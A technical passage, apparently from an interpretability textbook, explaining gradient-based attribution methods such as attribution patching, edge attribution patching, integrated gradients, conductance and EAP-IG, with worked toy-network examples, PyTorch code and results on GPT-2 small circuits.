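Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in a channel to get that channel's weight. The map $L$ is the weighted sum of the channels' activations, passed through a ReLU. If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position with activations of 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A position with activations of 0 and 5 has a sum of −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. Because it multiplies by the activations, Grad-CAM is closer to gradient times activation than to saliency, but it averages the gradient before multiplying.

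The ReLU removes evidence against the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it the maps sometimes also covered other objects and located the target less well. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for pixel saliency. But localisation is an imperfect test of attribution. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water, and the test would count that as an error.

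### Derivatives along a concept

A gradient at a hidden layer also gives the effect of a nudge in any chosen direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the rate of change is the dot product $g \cdot v$, called a directional derivative. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used this to test whether a classifier's output depends on a concept that people can name, such as stripes. They call the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors:

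1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images.
2. Record one hidden layer's activations on both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
3. Take $v$ as the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.
4. For each image of the class under study, such as zebras, compute $g \cdot v$, with the zebra logit as the metric.
5. Report the fraction of those images for which the result is positive.

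A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit on 90% of zebra images. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the logit only slightly on every image still gets a score of 1. Kim and colleagues note that a different version of the score could use magnitudes.

Any two sets of images give some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless directions by repeating the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and using a *t*-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The concepts they report as important include red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

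The test shows that the direction matters consistently, but not that it contains only the named concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. That direction evidently includes suits as well as people, so a high score could come from either.

### Gradient times activation

Setting an activation $a$ with gradient $g$ to zero changes it by $-a$, so the first-order estimate of the metric's change is $-g \cdot a$. The usual convention drops the minus sign, so a positive score means that zeroing the activation is estimated to lower the metric. For a vector, the score is the sum of the products over all entries.

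The score needs only one run, so it works on text that has no good corrupted version. Nanda applies it to attention patterns by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, and calls this attention attribution. On the indirect-object task, it picks out many of the important heads and shows which tokens they move information between. Heads often put a lot of weight on tokens that make no difference to the output, but those weights get low scores because their gradients are small.

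This estimate suits attention patterns well. The gradient at an attention weight doesn't pass back through the head's own softmax, so it can be large even when the weight is close to 1 and the gradients at the head's queries and keys are almost zero. The weight's immediate effect is also linear, since it scales a value vector.

The drawback is that zero is an arbitrary reference value, as it is in real ablation, and the score includes the activation's whole effect on the metric, not just the part involved in choosing between the names. Zero makes more sense for an SAE feature, because most features are off on most tokens and zero means the feature is absent.

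### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, introduced earlier as a cheap substitute for activation patching, replaces zero with the activation's value in a matched run. The full algorithm is:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input with gradient tracking on, and store those activations too.
3. Run one backward pass from the corrupted run's metric and read the gradient at each stored activation.
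4. At each address, multiply the gradient by the clean activation minus the corrupted one, entry by entry, and sum.

Written out, the estimated effect of patching the clean value into the corrupted run is

$$\Delta M \approx g_{\text{corrupted}} \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

This is Nanda's version. Syed and colleagues instead estimate the effect of patching corrupted values into the clean run, so they take the gradient from the clean run and reverse the sign of the difference. In both versions, the gradient comes from the run that receives the patch.

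The code below scores every MLP output in GPT-2 small, using the `model`, `tok`, `mary` and `john` from the first GPT-2 example, with the weights not frozen:

```python
def run(text):
    acts = {}
    def keep(i):
        def hook(module, args, output):
            acts[i] = output
        return hook
    handles = [block.mlp.register_forward_hook(keep(i))
               for i, block in enumerate(model.transformer.h)]
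    ids = tok(text, return_tensors="pt").input_ids
    logits = model(ids).logits[0, -1]
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
    return logits[mary] - logits[john], acts

start = "When John and Mary went to the store,"
with torch.no_grad():
    _, clean = run(start + " John gave the bag to")
M, corrupted = run(start + " Mary gave the bag to")

grads = torch.autograd.grad(M, list(corrupted.values()))
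scores = torch.stack([((clean[i] - corrupted[i]) * g).sum(-1)[0]
                      for i, g in enumerate(grads)]).detach()
```

The result has a row for each of the 12 layers and a column for each of the 14 tokens. The first nine columns should be zero apart from rounding, because the sentences are identical up to that point. Clearly nonzero values there suggest that the tokens are misaligned.

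The estimates for the toy network show how far off the method can be, and in which direction:

| Activation | Corrupted into clean: estimate | True change | Clean into corrupted: estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −16 | −12 | 0 | +4 |
| $r_1$ | −32 | −16 | 0 | +16 |
| $r_0$ | −48 | −16 | 0 | +16 |

For the neuron, the error is 4 in both directions because the metric is quadratic in $a$ when $r_0$ is fixed, and a gradient leaves out the quadratic term. On the clean run, this makes the estimate a third too large. On the corrupted run, the gradient is zero, so the estimate misses the whole effect. Averaging gradients along the path between the two values of $a$, as integrated gradients does, would remove this error.

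Changing the metric to $r_1$ makes the neuron's estimate exact, as shown earlier, but the estimate at $r_0$ is inexact. The estimated change from patching the corrupted $r_0$ into the clean run is −6, while the true change is −4. For the reverse patch, the estimate is +2 and the true change is +4. These errors come from the ReLU, which is on in one run and off in the other.

Nanda regards attribution patching as a way to find candidates to test with real patches. Missing an effect is usually worse than overestimating one, because an activation with an inflated score is rejected when tested, while one that scores zero never gets tested. So it seems worth computing scores in both directions, which takes one extra backward pass, and testing any activation that scores highly in either.

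### Where Nanda found that it works

Nanda compared attribution patching with real patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were accurate for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of every attention layer and nearly every MLP. They were inaccurate for the residual stream and the first MLP. Together, the accurate estimates recovered the broad outline of the mechanism that earlier work had found with real patches.

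Much of the difference comes from the size of the change. A head's output is a small part of the residual stream, so replacing it changes the input to later layers only slightly. Replacing the whole stream at one token is a large change, and the normalisation layers make the linear estimate especially poor there. Modified rules such as AtP*, covered in a later section, target some of these failures. Nanda thinks the estimate fails at the first MLP for a different reason. In GPT-2 small, this layer appears to extend the token embedding, and there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary".

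The method can also miss an effect at a head's query or key when the attention weights are saturated. Nanda expects it to work better where weights move gradually, say from 0.3 to 0.7, and for components close to the metric. He bases these expectations on intuition and on results from one task in a small model.

Some failures come from single-activation patching itself. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Restoring either one alone leaves the product at 0, and both gradients in the corrupted run are also 0. The gradient correctly estimates the effect of each patch, but neither method reveals that the two activations matter together. If a researcher suspects one of them, patching it in first gives the other a gradient of 1.

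The error is also sometimes useful. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which take over when an earlier head stops working. Under a real patch, the changes can cancel out, so the metric barely moves and the heads look unimportant. Nanda points out that a gradient doesn't capture the full compensation, so gradient scores can still identify the heads involved.

### Scores for connections

Unlike a score at a head's output, edge scores show which later components use that output. An edge is a connection from a sending component to a receiving one. Patching an edge changes what the receiver gets from the sender, while every other component still gets the original value.

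Because the residual stream is a sum, a change in the sender's output changes the receiver's input by the same amount, so the gradient at the edge is simply the gradient at the receiver's input. Patching a corrupted edge into the clean run therefore has the estimated effect

$$\Delta M \approx g_{\text{receiver input}} \cdot (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

where $u$ is the sender's output. The gradient must include only the path through the receiver. The module hooks described earlier return this partial gradient as `grad_input`, which is wrong for a score at the stream but right for an edge into that module. An attention head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, so each needs its own gradient. Nanda obtains the one for a key by multiplying the gradient at the key by the head's key matrix, treating the normalisation factor as fixed.

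The toy network has three edges, and patching each from the corrupted run into the clean run gives:

| Edge | Change sent | Gradient at receiver's input | Estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_0$ to the neuron | −2 | 16 | −32 | −12 |
| $r_0$ directly to $r_1$ | −2 | 8 | −16 | −12 |
| neuron to $r_1$ | −2 | 8 | −16 | −12 |

The neuron sends $2a$, which falls from 2 to 0. The scores of the two edges leaving $r_0$ add up to −48, the score at $r_0$, and those of the two edges entering $r_1$ add up to −32, the score at $r_1$. The estimates add exactly in this way, though the true effects do not. The edge into the neuron gets twice the score of the other edges because the neuron switches off halfway through the change, and the gradient doesn't reflect that.

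All the sending differences and receiving gradients are vectors of the same width, so a matrix multiplication gives the scores of all the edges at a token position without an extra backward pass. Real patching would need a separate run for each of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

### Comparison with automated circuit discovery

Syed and colleagues call the edge version edge attribution patching (EAP). It ranks all edges by absolute score and keeps the top ones as a circuit, the part of the model responsible for a task. They compared EAP with automated circuit discovery (ACDC), an earlier algorithm that removes edges after testing them with real patches.

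The comparison used three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand: identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year, and completing Python documentation strings. It measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest across all possible cut-offs. EAP did best on the first two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence as its metric did best on the third.

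On the indirect-object task, the scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for the other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits are imperfect, so an apparent false positive may be an edge that earlier researchers missed.

EAP succeeds despite inaccurate estimates. For the documentation task, which uses a small four-layer model, Syed and colleagues also measured the edges' true effects by patching each edge. EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in those effects. The worst errors they examined involved edges from the embeddings, where the metric rose steeply and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value.

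The line of best fit predicted a true effect of about 0.53 times the score, and Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. That conclusion is doubtful because a weak correlation gives a fitted slope well below 1 even when both sets of numbers have the same spread, as they nearly do here. Predicting the score from the true effect instead would give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the scores are half as large as they should be. The result is better evidence of scatter than of consistent overestimation.

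EAP probably does well despite the scatter because a ranking can stay mostly correct when most edges have almost no effect. Syed and colleagues got better results on the documentation task by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* likewise starts from the gradient estimates and adds a small number of real patches.

### Scores for SAE features

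With the SAE's error $\varepsilon$ added back, an activation vector is exactly $x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$. Raising $f_i$ by 1 moves $x$ by $d_i$, so by the chain rule the gradient at the feature is the gradient at $x$ dotted with the feature's direction. The attribution-patching scores are

$$\text{feature } i:\ (g_x \cdot d_i)\,(f_i' - f_i), \qquad \text{error}:\ g_x \cdot (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$$

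where primes mark values from the other run. If $g_x = (1, 2)$ and $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$, the gradient at the feature is 2.2. A feature that falls from 3 to 0 then scores −6.6. The scores of all the features plus the error add up exactly to the score of $x$, so a large error score means that the SAE has missed something the metric depends on.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used such scores to find which features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, control whether a verb is singular or plural. One pair of inputs was "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric was the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They found attribution patching generally accurate for features. As in Nanda's results, the exceptions were the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the true effects.

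The main experiments used a more accurate version that averages ten gradients. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

They also applied the scores to a classifier that had learned to predict professions from biographies in which gender perfectly matched profession. They used zero as the reference value because there was only one input at a time. One person looked through the high-scoring features and removed those related to gender. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, so the high-scoring features included many that the classifier had been relying on.

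The natural way to compute the SAE's error in code is $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. If gradients flow through this subtraction, raising a feature increases $\hat{x}$ and lowers the error by the same amount, so every feature has a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues prevent this by putting a stop-gradient on the error. That cuts off part of the gradient to earlier layers, so they also copy the gradient at the rebuilt activation, $\hat{x} + \varepsilon$, straight back to the original $x$. If only the feature scores matter, it is simpler to leave the SAE out of the run, take the gradient at $x$, and multiply it by the decoder directions afterwards.

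An edge from an earlier feature to a later one can also be scored. The score is the product of the earlier feature's change, the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the metric's gradient at the later feature.

### Signs and averages

The sign of a patching score depends on the metric, the direction of the patch and the order of the subtraction. When Syed and colleagues patched corrupted values into clean runs, edges from the heads that promote the right name scored −0.09 on average. Edges from the heads that suppress it averaged +0.31, because corrupting those edges helps the model. Patching in the other direction would normally reverse both signs. A table of scores is hard to use without a note such as "negative means that corrupting this component hurts performance".

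Absolute values belong after the sum over a vector's entries, not before it. Suppose the gradient is $(1, -1)$ and the activation changes by $(1, 1)$. The products are 1 and −1, so the score is 0, which is right because the two effects cancel. Summing the absolute values of the products instead gives 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same vectors into $(0, -\sqrt{2})$ and $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, and the sum of absolute products becomes 0. The effect of a patch doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so this sum can't be measuring it.

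A score averaged over examples should be the mean of the per-example products, not the product of the mean gradient and the mean activation. For toy inputs of 2 and 1.5, gradient times activation at the neuron is 16 and 5, so the mean score is 10.5. Multiplying the mean gradient by the mean activation gives 9.75. The gap can be much larger when the activation is high on the same examples where its gradient is high.

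Averaging by token position makes sense only if each position plays the same role in every example. Marks and colleagues average this way for sentences built from a template. For ordinary text, they sum each feature's effects over all positions before averaging over examples, so they learn which features matter but not at which positions.

GPT-2 small is biased towards "John" over "Mary" regardless of the sentence, partly because a fixed term raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". Nanda includes each pair of sentences both ways round, which swaps the roles of the two names, so that this bias cancels in the average. The metric must then be the right name's logit minus the wrong name's in each clean sentence, because otherwise the effects of interest would also cancel.

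### Randomisation tests

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this dependence and applied both to image classifiers.

The first test replaces the model's weights with random values, one layer after another starting from the output, until no learned weights remain. It compares the scores at each stage with the original ones. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network can memorise them, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Its scores should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

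| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | changes clearly in both tests |
| Grad-CAM | changes clearly in both tests |
| Guided Backprop | almost unchanged by random weights |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost unchanged by random weights |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs change, but the outline of the image remains |

Guided Backprop alters the backward pass by discarding negative gradients at every ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which produces an attractive outline of any picture without using a model.

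The last row of the table matters most for the scores in this section. With a large image classifier, the rank correlation between the original and randomised scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. This is because each gradient is multiplied by its activation. For activations of 0, 0, 3 and 5, random gradients of 2, −1, 1 and −1 give scores of 0, 0, 3 and −5. The signs are meaningless, but the sizes still follow the activations. A plot of absolute gradient-times-activation scores can therefore look sensible even if the gradient is noise.

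*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing the test isn't sufficient, since a program that printed random numbers would also pass.

The tests drew objections from the start. A shorter forerunner, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly's reply, *A Note about* (2018), showed maps for increasingly random networks and printed under each one the sum of its integrated-gradients scores. That sum approximates the difference in logit between the image and a black one. Rescaling a map to a fixed range discards this information. Adebayo and colleagues accept this but maintain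 that the loss doesn't affect how people perceive the maps.

Later papers returned to the design of the tests, among them *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). The procedure itself limits the test, because while only the top layers are random, every activation below them keeps its trained value. A score that multiplies by one of those activations will keep some of its pattern even if the method works correctly, so similarity alone doesn't prove that the method ignores the model. Researchers still use the weight test, for example on an image transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

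For scores inside a language model, this suggests randomising only the layers after the chosen address. The activations then stay the same and only the gradients change, so any remaining similarity between the signed scores can't come from the learned weights of those later layers. Another check is to rank by the activations alone. If that ranking is nearly identical to the ranking by score, the gradient is adding little.

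## Integrated gradients at internal activations

A single gradient can be close to zero at an activation that the metric depends on heavily. For example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply from 0 and levels off just below 1. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ it gains 0.993, but its gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so multiplying that gradient by the change in $x$ accounts for about 3% of the gain. The gradient at $x = 0$ is 5, which overstates the gain fivefold. Researchers call this levelling off "saturation". It can occur in many places in a language model, such as softmaxes in the attention layers and at the output that put nearly all their weight on one option.

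Integrated gradients averages the gradient between a reference value and the actual value. For this function, the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 0.993, which equals the function's increase over that interval because the interval has length 1.

### Definition and axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the method for a network's inputs. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of entry $i$ is

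$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the blended input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, with all entries moving together. The integral is the average gradient at entry $i$ along this line.

By the chain rule, the metric changes along this line at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial M/\partial x_i$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the property called completeness:

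$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = M(x) - M(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms because, in every experiment they considered, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the attribution method, odd behaviour in the model or unnatural test inputs.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one entry and give different outputs, that entry scores above or below zero |
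| Dummy | An entry that the function does not depend on scores zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function give the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable entries with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores |

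Plain gradients violate sensitivity. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but it is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ gives the function's only input a score of zero.

Integrating gradients along any smooth path from baseline to input satisfies every axiom in the table except symmetry. Among single paths, only the straight line also guarantees symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can satisfy all the axioms by averaging over several paths. The Shapley value from game theory, for example, switches the entries from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each entry's effect over every possible order. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each entry one half.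 Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

The axioms behind integrated gradients concern a network's inputs, so they leave open how to apply the method to internal activations. Implementation invariance has no direct counterpart for a hidden neuron, because another network that computes the same function may not contain that neuron.

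### What moves along the path

To score an internal activation, a researcher can interpolate between the two inputs and let the activation change as a result, or interpolate the activation directly, either alone or together with the rest of its layer. These three methods give different scores, even in the toy network.

Let $d$ be the copy of $r_0$ that goes directly to $r_1$, so $M = (d + 2a)^2$. From the corrupted run to the clean run, $d$ rises from 0 to 2, the neuron $a$ from 0 to 1, and $M$ from 0 to 16.

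| Version | Neuron | Direct path | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation, no path | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Each activation moved alone | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Whole layer moved together | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Input moved, average gradient times activation difference | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Input moved, conductance | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Expanding the square gives $M = d^2 + 4a^2 + 4da$, and on the clean run these terms are 4, 4 and 8. The direct path is responsible for $d^2$ and the neuron for $4a^2$, but the cross term $4da$ requires both. Most of the disagreement in the table comes from how that 8 is assigned between the direct path and the neuron.

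If only the neuron moves, $d$ stays at 2 and the gradient at the neuron is $8 + 8a$, which averages 12 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. This credits the neuron with its own 4 and all of the shared 8, which is the true effect of removing it, since $M$ would fall from 16 to 4. Scoring the direct path the same way counts the shared 8 again, so the two scores add up to 24.

If the whole layer moves together, $d = 2\alpha$ and $a = \alpha$. The gradient at the neuron is $16\alpha$, which averages 8. Each activation gets half of the shared term, and the scores add up to 16.

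As the input moves from 0 to 2, the neuron stays off until $x = 1$ and makes its entire change in the second half of the path. The gradient at the neuron averages 2 in the first half and 10 in the second, or 6 overall. Multiplying 6 by the neuron's total change of 1 weights both halves equally, even though the neuron changed only in the second. The direct path also gets 6, so the sum is 12 instead of 16 and completeness fails. The same calculation at $r_1$ also gives 12, although the whole change of 16 passes through $r_1$.

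Conductance corrects this by weighting the gradient at each point by how fast the activation is moving there:

$$\text{Cond}_a = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The first half of the path now contributes nothing to the neuron's score, and the second half contributes 10. The direct path moves at a steady rate and keeps its 6, which completes the 16. Both input-based scores can come from the same set of gradients:

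```python
import torch

edges = torch.linspace(0, 2, 1001)                    # 1,000 steps from x = 0 to x = 2
x = ((edges[1:] + edges[:-1]) / 2).requires_grad_()   # the middle of each step
a = torch.relu(x - 1)
M = (x + 2 * a) ** 2
g = torch.autograd.grad(M.sum(), a)[0]                # gradient at the neuron

change = torch.relu(edges - 1).diff()                 # the neuron's change in each step
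print(g.mean() * change.sum())                        # about 6
print((g * change).sum())                             # about 10
```

The conductances of a set of activations add up to the full change in the metric only if every route from input to metric passes through the set exactly once. The neurons of one transformer MLP do not meet this condition, because the residual stream also carries information around them. Their conductances add up to the part of the change that passes through that MLP.

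### Which version to use

The right version for predicting the effect of patching an activation moves only that activation. This is rarely worth doing for a single neuron, because completeness makes the score equal to the effect of the patch, which one forward pass measures exactly. It is useful when the patch replaces a vector and the researcher wants to divide the effect among the vector's SAE features. All the features then move together while everything upstream keeps its clean value, and their scores, including the score of the SAE's error term, add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. Marks and colleagues averaged their ten gradients this way.

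Moving a complete layer together suits dividing the whole difference between two runs among that layer's activations. Conductance also divides the whole difference, but it accounts for when each activation changes as the input changes, so it suits questions about how the input's effect travels through the network. Averaging gradients over blended inputs and multiplying by the activation difference has the weakest justification of the four methods, but it takes little compute to rank every connection in a model this way, and EAP-IG uses it for that.

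*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) applies six methods, including layer integrated gradients and layer conductance, to the last layer of a language model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. It treats disagreement between the methods as a defect and trains a second network towards a weighted average of their scores. Some of that disagreement is probably legitimate. In the toy network, 8 and 10 are correct answers to slightly different questions, but their average, 9, is not a correct answer to either.

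### Conductance and ablation

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?* and tested it on an image classifier. For 100 images, they switched off highly ranked filters one at a time and measured how far the predicted class's score fell. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. The drops in score had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.07 with the activation alone. Internal influence is an earlier measure that averages the gradient over blended inputs without multiplying by any change.

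Internal influence can even have the wrong sign. If a hidden unit computes $-x$ and the network outputs that unit's value, an input of 1 gives an output of −1. The output's gradient with respect to the unit is +1 everywhere, so the unit's internal influence is +1, while its conductance is −1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the lead of gradient times activation an artefact of removing filters one at a time, which resembles taking a gradient. The toy network supports a related explanation: removing one filter measures the effect of changing that filter alone, while conductance divides up a different quantity, so there is no reason to expect the two to match.

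Conductance did better than gradient times activation at finding filters that characterise a class. Small classifiers trained on only the five highest-scoring filters averaged 69% accuracy over four sets of classes when the filters were scored by conductance, and 57% when they were scored by gradient times activation. With 20 filters the difference was smaller, at 88% against 84%.

Their original formula differentiates the neuron with respect to every input entry and sums the results. This scaled poorly, so they limited the ablation study to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that the sum equals an integral along the neuron's own path, the form given above. This form doesn't need those derivatives, because subtracting the neuron's values at successive steps gives how far it moved. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this faster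 version, called Neuron Integrated Gradients, to find important neurons in a model that ranks search results.

### Baselines and expected gradients

Every score depends on the baseline. The toy neuron scores 12 when it alone is moved from a baseline of 0, but 7 when the baseline is 0.5, its average over the clean and corrupted runs, because $M$ is already 9 at $a = 0.5$. An activation that equals its baseline scores zero, however strongly the metric depends on it.

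Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A low output isn't enough by itself, because a photograph with tiny adversarial changes can also score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from it would partly reflect those changes. For text they use an embedding of all zeros. No token has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit.

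Inside a language model, the usual baselines are the activation from the corrupted run, the activation's mean over a dataset, and zero. The mean doesn't need a matched input, though the activation may never take that value. With any of these baselines, most points on the path are artificial. For example, the midpoint between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary" isn't the embedding of any name, and the model's gradient there may have little to do with how it handles real names.

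Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list another option, which is to draw baselines at random from the training data. Averaging integrated gradients over such baselines gives expected gradients:

$$\text{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

Each sample in expected gradients uses one baseline $x'$ and one random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so it needs only one gradient. The scores add up to $M(x)$ minus the average of $M$ over the baselines. Using the average baseline instead can give a different result. If the toy neuron's baseline is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, its scores are 12 and 0, with a mean of 6, whereas the average baseline of 0.5 gives 7. Expected gradients suits questions about what distinguishes an input from typical ones. A clean and corrupted pair has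 only one relevant baseline, so random sampling of $\alpha$ only replaces regular steps with noisier ones.

### Steps and cost

In practice an average over $m$ points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues place them at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, so the last point is the actual input. The midpoints of the $m$ intervals take no more computation and are usually more accurate:

| Points on $1 - e^{-5x}$ | Ends of intervals | Midpoints | Exact |
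|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the true change, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. It recommends comparing the sum with $M(x) - M(x')$ and adding steps if they disagree. This check works for conductance and for a whole layer moved together, but not when the score is an activation difference times the average gradient over blended inputs. In the toy network, that version gives 12 instead of 16 even with infinitely many steps.

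Blending the inputs gives gradients at every layer in the same $m$ forward and backward passes. Moving activations directly takes a separate set of passes for each layer, because moving an early layer would disturb the values of later ones. With five steps, the 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small need 120 forward and backward passes instead of five, though each can start partway through the model. (A second-order correction is an alternative that estimates the curvature instead of sampling the path.)

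### EAP-IG

EAP-IG is edge attribution patching with the gradient averaged over blended inputs. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted sentences, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$ is

$$\Delta M \approx (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v\Big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient at the receiver's input. With $m = 1$ this is ordinary edge attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues tried up to 50 steps on three tasks and found little improvement beyond three, so they settled on five. They suggest two reasons why so few suffice. Clean and corrupted sentences are much closer together than a photograph and a black image, and a good ranking of edges doesn't need an accurate integral.

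They judged the rankings by faithfulness, which measures how much performance a circuit of high-scoring edges keeps when all other edges are corrupted. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model on clean inputs, and 0 means it performs as well as the full model on corrupted inputs.

EAP-IG matched or beat ordinary attribution patching on all six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 for choosing a later year and at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits below 1,000 edges. It had missed the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, the layer where Nanda also found attribution patching's estimates poor. But on the indirect-object task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly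 passed 0.8. EAP-IG kept its advantage in the larger GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

The improvement seems to come mainly from better identifying the few edges that decide whether a circuit works, rather than from more accurate estimates overall. EAP-IG's average error was only slightly smaller than that of ordinary attribution patching, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the ranking from real patches. It did agree better on roughly the top 50 edges, and its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task.

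Hanna and colleagues also compared several ways of averaging. Moving the activations layer by layer, as Marks and colleagues do, worked about as well as EAP-IG but took longer. A version in AutoCircuit, a library for finding circuits, moves all activations in all layers at once, and did worse on every task but one. The simplest alternative averages the gradients of only the clean and corrupted runs. EAP-IG did better than this only on subject-verb agreement.

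The toy network suggests why two gradients can be enough. The neuron's gradient is 16 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted one, so averaging them gives it a score of 8. The direct path also scores 8, and the total is the correct 16. Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives the exact total whenever the metric is quadratic in a layer's activations, and it doesn't need any artificial inputs. It still misses an effect if the metric is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

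### EAP-GP

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found an edge in GPT-2 small with that kind of gradient. The gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path, so several of the five points in EAP-IG gave almost no information. EAP-GP chooses a different path for each pair of inputs. At each step, it moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted input. The score is again the average gradient over the points on this path, multiplied by the activation difference.

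| Method, with 97.5% of edges removed | Faithfulness, indirect object | Time | Faithfulness, later year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
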